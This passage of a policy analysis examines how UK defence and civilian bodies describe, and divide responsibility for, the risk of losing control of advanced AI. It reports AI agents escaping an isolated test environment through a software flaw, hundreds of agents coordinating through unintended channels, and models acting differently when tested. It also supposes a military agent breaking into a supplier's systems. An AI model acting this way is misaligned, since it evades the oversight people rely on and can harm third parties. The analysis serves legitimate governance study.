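That last point is a change from the intelligence-based annex of 2023, because McCallum explicitly set aside the need for intent. The speech is much weaker evidence about what MI5 does, because he ended the passage with "We're on the case" and announced no team, budget or plan.

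McCallum named AISI, then part of a civilian department, alongside two intelligence agencies, but not the MOD or its laboratory, Dstl. Although he was only giving examples, his choices suggest that the important division is between bodies that study AI as a possible source of danger and those that mainly use it. Judging by its public statements, MI5 is closer to AISI than to the MOD in this respect.

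### The Lords debates

The speech led to a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces from the official record. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted McCallum's warning and asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He wanted ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. He thanked the campaign group ControlAI, which wants such a ban, for help with his speech.

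Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, thought instead that if people lost control, it would be because they had designed systems for which "no one is responsible" and in which no one could intervene in time. She was worried about dependence on foreign suppliers and cited a £240 million contract that the MOD had just given the American company Palantir to support "critical operational decision-making". Her example was a case, in the armed forces, of the slow handover of control that the 2023 discussion paper described.

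Baroness Harding said that AISI asked what models currently do, and that somebody also needed to ask what models should do. She proposed an inquiry like the one Mary Warnock led on human embryo research in the 1980s, which recommended a 14-day limit on keeping embryos at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. AISI's evidence cannot settle how much risk the country should accept. Her inquiry would have addressed that question, which ministers had not clearly assigned to anyone.

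Lord Leong replied for the government. He said McCallum's warning was about responsibility, not panic or science fiction, and that advanced AI had become relevant to national security, the economy and public safety. He pointed to AISI's testing, its alignment research (up to £15 million, by his figure) and work with "the national security community". He did not name a minister or department in charge of the risk or mention the MOD, although Kidron had.

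Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether regulating AI at the point of use gave its developers "a free pass". Leong answered that AI has several layers, such as infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

The Lords returned to the subject three weeks later, on 29 January, in a debate about an international moratorium on superintelligence, not directly about MI5's warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the debate, was particularly concerned about defence. He said that major powers wanted AI for military advantage but could lose control of their own military systems as they built more AI into them. He thought this gave even rival countries a shared interest in an agreement.

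Several peers agreed about the danger but saw problems with a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would help North Korea or terrorists develop the technology first. Lord Tarassenko believed nobody could enforce a moratorium, and asked the government to consult on giving AISI a basis in law and requiring companies to give it access to their models. Ministers had already said in January 2025 that they intended to make AISI a statutory body.

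Lloyd, replying for the government, said she could not speculate on legislation. She said that to make sure the government acts on AISI's findings, the institute shares evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and "other national security organisations". The last phrase could include the MOD, but she did not say so, and she did not respond to Hunt's argument about military systems. Peers had now raised defence in two debates within a month, and both times a minister from outside the MOD replied without discussing it.

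The MOD did comment on frontier AI that March, when one of its ministers answered a question on the subject and treated it as a matter of foreign suppliers. Each department answered for its own area, so a question that fell between them could go unanswered.

### The move to the centre

Burnham's reorganisation in July 2026 partly fixed this by moving AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. A science department can only ask the MOD to cooperate, whereas the Cabinet Office is close to the prime minister and exists partly to make departments work together. In November, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham himself about the limits of oversight.

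Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the new AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan (2026), by then minister of state for AI, told Parliament on 12 October in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the taskforce was leading the government's wider work on getting the benefits of AI while being resilient to its risks. The taskforce is now the best candidate for overall owner of the risk, but its remit combines growth, public services and safety. Narayan did not say who sits on it, whether the MOD takes part, or whether it can overrule a department that wants to use AI faster than AISI thinks wise.

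Not all of the responsibilities that moved went to the centre. Work on cyber security for businesses went to the culture department, which is again called the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) shows that the change was unfinished in September, since it carries the new department's initials but the government website still lists the old department as its publisher. Loss of control now involves at least two civilian departments, whereas before it was mainly the responsibility of one.

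### The October measures

Narayan's statement accompanied a press release from the Cabinet Office, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The MOD was not among them, and neither the release's account of the new measures nor Narayan's statement gives it a role.

Much of the package was about using AI to defend against hackers. In two pilots, government experts had used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in the code of 18 departments, and ministers extended the programme. Narayan also said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after talks with developers and the US government to keep its access.

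The planning for incidents is the part most relevant to loss of control. Narayan told MPs to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Government would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and help the people affected. He announced a "specialist capability" to respond to major incidents, but officials were only taking "first steps" and developing plans with the cyber security centre, the digital and culture department and AISI.

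The Cabinet Office said that an incident with AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies that governments are designed to handle. AISI's accident in July was a small example. AISI ran the test, investigated what happened and is now helping to plan the national response to such incidents. It has been open about its mistakes, but the next investigation would be more convincing if someone else led it.

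Narayan's phrase "behave unexpectedly" also brings the civilian and defence approaches closer together, because it resembles the wording of the 2022 defence strategy. Under a plan based on that phrase, officials could step in without first establishing whether an agent had a goal of its own. The cyber security centre had taken a similarly practical line in August, when it urged organisations to limit what agents can access, monitor them, and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

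By early December, the main jobs were divided roughly like this:

| Job | Who has it, according to public statements |
|---|---|
| Gathering evidence on loss of control | AISI |
| Leading wider work on AI's benefits and risks | The AI Taskforce |
| Looking ahead to threats from autonomous AI | MI5, which expects GCHQ and AISI to do the same |
| Advising organisations that use AI agents | The National Cyber Security Centre |
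| Planning for incidents with agents | The Cabinet Office, with AISI, the cyber security centre and the digital and culture department |
| Accepting the risk of a military AI system | Risk owners in the MOD, or senior officials and ministers for the highest risks |
| Deciding how much risk of losing control Britain should accept | Nobody named |

### The cyber security bill

The October measures also linked loss of control to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament and is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The bill began in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), and MPs debated it at second reading on 6 January 2026.

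Ministers did not originally present the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a way to deal with AI that escapes control. When MPs asked about its scope, Narayan said the government had deliberately kept it "tight" (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*). It covered services whose failure would put lives in imminent danger. He pointed to AISI for understanding the risk from AI agents.

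By 12 October the bill had reached the Lords and Narayan was considering how to strengthen it against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". The options he mentioned were identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that spread across organisations, and investigating incidents so that others could learn from them. Aviation has long used near-miss reports to share lessons. They could be especially useful for AI agents, because a failed attempt to get round a barrier still reveals something about an agent's behaviour.

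A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Ministers would set the detailed rules later, in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argued that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. It could apply to a developer simply because an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith accepted that AI risks are real but objected to the lack of scrutiny. The government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected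 Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it.

The complaint about scrutiny is strong, especially because so much depends on rules that ministers have yet to write. Smith's other main argument is that regulation could slow Britain's access to the foreign models it relies on. The evidence is research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. In the EU, which regulates AI more heavily, the figure was 11%. The British delays happened before the clause existed, so they show that access is fragile but don't show how much the clause would affect it.

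If Smith is right about the clause's scope, it would partly address the oldest objection to AISI, that it can find a dangerous model but has no power to act. But the powers would belong to the government, and ministers would still have to decide who used them and what part AISI played.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still saw large gaps in November, and their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten. These include the failure to define harms and acceptable risks, and the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of a "power to stop", and of legal powers to get access to models. Peers had already asked in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Ministers have so far relied mostly on persuasion. Narayan told AI companies in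 October, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", which leaves each company to judge whether it can control them.

Military AI does not fit neatly into these arrangements. Suppose the Army's planning agent from the earlier example failed to reach an officer and then broke into the ordering system of a haulage company that also delivers to hospitals. The MOD could withdraw the agent at once, the National Cyber Security Centre could help the company, and AISI could examine the model. But other organisations might be running agents on the same model, and somebody would have to decide whether those agents should be stopped too. The MOD's rules do not apply to those organisations, and the incident plans announced in October do not yet set out who would make that decision or how the MOD would warn them.

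## Why one government describes the risk in two ways

Nobody in government appears to have explained publicly why defence and civilian officials describe this risk differently. There are eight plausible explanations, and each implies something different about what should be on record.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| *Timing.* Defence officials wrote before ChatGPT | Later defence texts move towards the civilian account |
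| *Subject.* Military systems do one limited job | Defence language changes once the forces use general-purpose models |
| *Role.* The MOD uses AI, while AISI examines it | Any body that runs an AI system writes about it as the MOD does |
| *Genre.* A directive gives orders, while a discussion paper can speculate | Civilian instructions read like defence ones, and speculative defence papers read like civilian ones |
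| *Remit.* Another body leads on the risk | The MOD leaves the subject to that body and refers people to it |
| *Incentives.* Naming the risk would cost the MOD something | The MOD avoids other embarrassing risks too |
| *Belief.* Defence officials think loss of control very unlikely | They say so when they speak freely |
| *Secrecy.* The analysis exists but is classified | Traces of it appear in public rules or budgets |

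Several of these could be true at once.

### Timing and subject

Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in February 2024 that he recognised whole paragraphs of the 2022 defence strategy from work his team had written in 2018. At the same hearing, the MP Jesse Norman remarked that nobody had heard of a large language model two years earlier. Officials who drew on drafts from 2018 had little reason to discuss frontier models. But they could have drawn on the idea of AI escaping control, because ministers had named the risk of non-aligned AGI in the National AI Strategy nine months before the defence strategy came out.

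Timing explains what came later much less well. The 2024 directive on dependable AI does not adopt the civilian account. In October 2025, Luke Pollard said that all AI in defence "must be legal and responsible", according to Parallel Parliament. A year later, an MP asked the Foreign Office how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The minister replied that Britain promotes "safe, legal and ethical" development and use, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026). A question about regulation was likely to get that kind of answer, but the official wording had hardly changed in four years.

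There has been one clear change. In 2022, the Ministry of Defence wrote that AI "is not itself a threat". In 2026, according to its *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, the defence secretary promised MPs £115 million to raise Britain's defences against "the threats of AI". One of the two programmes this funds is on biosecurity, so part of the money is for countering misuse. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the other will build the government's ability to respond to incidents with AI agents. In *Fresh funding aimed at UK Armed Forces' transformation*, the trade body ADS also lists addressing the risks from autonomous agents among the money's purposes.

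A defence spending plan now helps pay for work on AI that exceeds its instructions. However, the programme is for government as a whole, so it does not show that the ministry has changed how it thinks about its own AI agents.

The promised two-year refresh of the 2022 strategy is also late. The delay explains why a text written before ChatGPT's release is still the main strategy, but not why officials wrote newer documents in the same terms.

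The explanation that civilian and defence documents cover different subjects has weakened in a similar way. A mine-hunting boat has a limited set of actions, so officials could reasonably think about it differently from a general-purpose model. But the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* includes large language models among its examples. By June 2026, according to Knighton, soldiers in Estonia were using AI agents and language models to make decisions faster under Project Asgard. The two subjects now overlap considerably, but the difference in language remains.

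### Role and genre

The summer of 2026 was a good test of the explanation from role, because AISI had an accident with agents it was running itself. Companies reported similar incidents. In his September statement, Narayan described an agent that used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and a case in which hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through unintended channels. He then told Parliament that existing good security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

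When a civilian minister had to say what the operators should have done, he talked about controls and monitoring, as a defence safety engineer might have. The National Cyber Security Centre gave organisations similar advice in August. Advice to operators has to consist of things they can do, so this supports the explanation based on genre as well as the one based on role.

AISI also investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, which the defence rules do not require. An organisation that runs a system can therefore still ask about its tendencies. Buyers have their own reasons to ask, because AI can "drift in behavior once delivered", as CSIS puts it. The MOD's role explains why it starts with controls, but not why its published rules cover only controls.

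Genre explains only part of the difference between civilian and defence documents. Civilian instructions read like defence ones, but speculative defence papers do not read like speculative civilian ones. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 study of the world up to 2055 could have explored AI escaping control, but it mostly discussed people misusing AI. The civilian command paper that founded AISI named loss of control even though it was official policy.

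Military habits of thought may explain some of the remaining difference. In *Bright Prospects*, a survey of British defence AI, Payne (2022) found that military discussions kept returning to the importance of human judgement. The doubts he reported about performance were that AI might not withstand enemy countermeasures, might be biased, and might fail in new situations. He also thought that comparing AI to electricity overlooked the fact that AI is a technology for making decisions.

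At a House of Commons Defence Committee evidence session in March 2024, an MP asked James Cartlidge, then minister for defence procurement, to define meaningful human control. He gave the example of Phalanx, a naval gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. In his view, humans are involved because they set its parameters and switch it on. He was answering a question about who is responsible, and his answer is a good one for a gun with fixed parameters.

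Robert Entman's *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993) describes a frame as including a moral judgement as well as a problem, a cause and a remedy. In the defence documents, that judgement usually falls on a particular party, such as an adversary who misuses AI or a team that cuts corners. This suits the law of war, under which somebody must answer for an attack. In the civilian account, a system can acquire a harmful goal that nobody wanted it to have, and there may be no obvious person to blame. Defence officials may find such a risk harder to fit into their documents, although this is an inference from how they write and none of them has said it.

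### Remit

A simpler possible explanation comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, who argued in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) that much of what looks like a government's decision is the output of large organisations following their own routines. For example, American analysts could recognise the Soviet missile sites in Cuba partly because the crews had built them in the same layout they used at home. On this view, the MOD wrote a plan for adopting equipment safely because it does so for any new technology, and AISI produces tests because ministers set it up to test.

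Stringer testified that each of the armed services was allowed to take its own approach to digital technology, and described good people working in "slightly over-siloed areas". Such an organisation could easily overlook a risk that belongs to no single project.

Allison also described a different process, in which officials bargain and reach a compromise that nobody quite wanted. If the MOD and AISI had fought over how to describe the risk, there might be leaks, rival briefings or oddly worded joint statements. There is little public sign of this. The two bodies mostly seem to have written their documents separately.

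Parliamentary answers are weaker evidence of a department's remit than they look. In December 2025, an MP used the wording of MI5's warning to ask the science department whether the government had considered how to reduce the risk. Narayan replied for the department, but because the MP had chosen which department to ask, his reply doesn't show that the MOD had left the subject to the science department. Answers to peers are better evidence because peers address their questions to the government as a whole. When a peer asked about superintelligence and national security, the government chose Lloyd, a science minister, to answer, and she pointed to AISI.

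MI5's warning rules out the idea that security bodies as such avoid the subject. MI5 and AISI both have the job of looking for danger, and a peer quoted warnings from both in a debate that Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reproduces. AISI's warning was about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

The public version of the MOD's directive does not mention AISI, which counts against remit as the explanation. If the MOD had knowingly left the risk to AISI, the directive should tell project teams to consult AISI about frontier models. Officials may have assumed that somebody else was dealing with the risk, without any agreement that somebody would.

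In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Stephen Krasner argued that Allison's approach excuses elected leaders, who choose the people in charge and can overrule them. His objection applies to Britain, where Burnham moved AISI to the centre of government within weeks of taking office. A prime minister can therefore also make someone responsible for this risk. If nobody in defence has that job, ministers are responsible for that as well as officials.

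### Incentives

The ministry had several reasons not to dwell on AI escaping control, the clearest being competition. Cartlidge told the committee that Britain would always obey international law but its adversaries might not, so it "should be wary of overly restraining our development efforts". Committee members were also pressing the ministry to move faster.

Recruitment is another possible reason. In the 2022 strategy, the Ministry of Defence warned of a severe shortage of AI skills, considered paying specialists extra, and planned to work with universities to "dispel myths" about defence work. It also said its immediate challenge was to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust "do not impede our legitimate, responsible and ethical development of AI". An official with that aim might well hesitate to write that the ministry's own systems could one day resist correction.

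The politics of autonomous weapons is another reason. Ministers had already refused to define such weapons, partly because they feared a definition would help bring about a treaty banning some of them. An official warning that military AI might escape control would give campaigners for a treaty a strong argument.

All of these incentives are real, but the ministry does not seem to have wanted to hide every embarrassing risk. In 2022 it wrote openly about bias, unpredictable behaviour, accidental escalation and reduced human control over operations. Some of these risks are at least as useful to its critics as loss of control.

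Civilian bodies also have incentives to emphasise the risk. Sunak wanted his summit to matter, and AISI's budget depends on ministers taking frontier risks seriously. But AISI has also published reassuring results, such as finding no confirmed sabotage in four models, which suggests that its incentives do not determine what it reports.

The published documents show that these pressures existed, but not that anyone left out loss of control because of them. Early drafts or the drafters' recollections might settle the question.

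### Belief

Defence officials may think that AI is very unlikely to escape control, but they have not said so in public. The strongest scepticism in any of the official texts is in the civilian discussion paper, which reports that many experts think the likelihood "very low".

Knighton, the most senior officer to speak freely, admitted some sympathy with the "doomsters" in his June speech. He also described a robotic engine laboratory in Cambridge as a long way short of "recursive self-improvement", the idea of AI repeatedly building better AI, so he knew the vocabulary of the debate. One speech does not show what the whole ministry thinks, but this one is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that the danger is imaginary.

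The ministry is hurrying to put frontier models onto secret networks, but officials could support this while holding very different beliefs about how likely loss of control is. Suppose they think that loss of control would be 50 times as bad as the military gain from adopting AI would be good. They should then adopt it if doing so raises the chance of loss of control by less than two percentage points. One official might put that chance at 1% and think all of it would come from British adoption. Another might put it at 20% but think 19 points of this would exist anyway because other countries are adopting the same technology. Both think British adoption adds one point, so both would go ahead.

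The second official's reasoning resembles the argument ministers and commanders make about adversaries. It depends heavily on the 19-point figure, which nobody knows how to estimate, and it becomes dangerous if every country reasons the same way.

### What outsiders cannot see

Classified analysis could contradict any of these conclusions. Payne warned that much information about defence AI is secret and that any outside account is liable to miss important details. In 2021 ministers promised to work with the security services on AI as a top-level security issue, so such analysis probably exists.

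The Ministry of Defence has published some records of its internal discussions. Its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) record a briefing on AI agents, followed by a talk by Steven Meers of Dstl on their implications for defence. The briefing's examples of risks were inaccurate language models, hacking, bias and personalised spam. None of these is an agent that works against its user. But these were only examples, and the panel's advisers may not see secret work. In December 2025, according to the ministry, panel members asked to meet more often so that they could help inform policy.

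Secret analysis would be of little use unless it reached the people who test and run the systems. If the ministry had concluded that models may behave differently when they detect a test, its project teams would need to know. The public directive does not include this information. Internal guidance might, but outsiders cannot check.

On the public evidence, role and remit explain the most. They account for why the MOD writes about controls, why MI5 sounds more like AISI, and why the difference persisted after ChatGPT's release and the forces' move to general-purpose models. Timing explains much of the 2022 strategy. Incentives probably made it easier to stay silent, but that is a guess about motives. No public evidence suggests that the two sides hold very different beliefs about how likely the danger is.

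### Whether the division does harm

If the difference comes mainly from role and remit, it may be a sensible division of labour. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, while the MOD is short of qualified experts. A second AISI inside the MOD would compete for the same few people and probably do the work less well. It makes more sense for AISI to study how models behave and for the MOD to decide where to use them.

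The defence rules also work without any theory of what an AI system wants, as the example of the Army's agent showed. Narayan judged that ordinary security measures would have prevented the summer's incidents, which suggests that this approach can achieve a lot.

Hospitals, however, rely on a drug regulator that can refuse a licence and makes sure that doctors know about side effects. AISI cannot refuse anything, and no published rule sets out how its findings reach the officer who accepts the risk of a military system. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, by the technology trade body techUK, calls Britain's testing organisations "fragmented and under-resourced" and says that who evaluates the MOD's AI systems is becoming an urgent question. Some of techUK's members sell technology and testing, so it has an interest in the answer, but AISI's findings still have no published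 route to that officer.

Narayan's reassurance also has limits, because meeting cyber security standards did not protect the organisations affected in the summer's incidents. He said in the same statement that they had all met the standards that applied to them.

Critics of the division can also point out that the gap is in the area with the highest stakes, since the Ministry of Defence decides how much control to give AI over weapons. The ministry wrote in 2022 that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". techUK (2026) still found that responsibility was spread across the organisation and that oversight was often tied to particular uses.

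Oversight of that kind can miss a risk even if every risk owner does the job perfectly. Suppose 40 military systems run on the same frontier model, and each owner correctly estimates a 1% chance a year of serious unwanted behaviour. If the faults are unrelated, one system will misbehave every two and a half years on average, and the chance of all 40 doing so in the same year is practically zero. But if the fault is in the shared model and one event triggers it everywhere, there is a 1% chance each year that all 40 will misbehave together. Both cases average 0.4 failures a year and each owner sees the same 1%, so only someone looking across all 40 systems could tell them apart.

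The ministry could answer that it has such a person. Cartlidge told the committee that the defence secretary was ultimately responsible for AI and that Paul Lincoln, then second permanent secretary, was responsible for it day to day. Under the directive, the highest risks go to the second permanent secretary. John Spellar, an MP on the committee, suggested to Lincoln that AI must be a relatively small part of his job. A more serious problem is that the second permanent secretary is also responsible for driving AI adoption. In 2022, Whittlestone and colleagues suggested that the ministry consider the "three lines" model used in business, in which some people own a risk, others oversee them, and a third group checks independently. AISI could be part of that third group for frontier models.

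A better reply to the critics is that the deaths so far have had more ordinary causes. The American strike on a school in Iran reportedly resulted from old data and poor human checking. Cole and Wilkinson also describe a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war. If a ministry moved its few experts from targeting errors to hypothetical escapes, more people might die. This is a strong argument against making loss of control the main concern of defence policy, but a weaker one against having someone read AISI's results and ask which military systems use the same model, which would take only a small team.

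The division is therefore a sensible way to organise expertise, but it becomes harmful where knowledge has to pass from one side to the other. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created an inspectorate of four in 1833. In his terms, AISI now has inspectors but no law behind them, while the MOD has rules and the power to enforce them but too few people who can inspect a frontier model.
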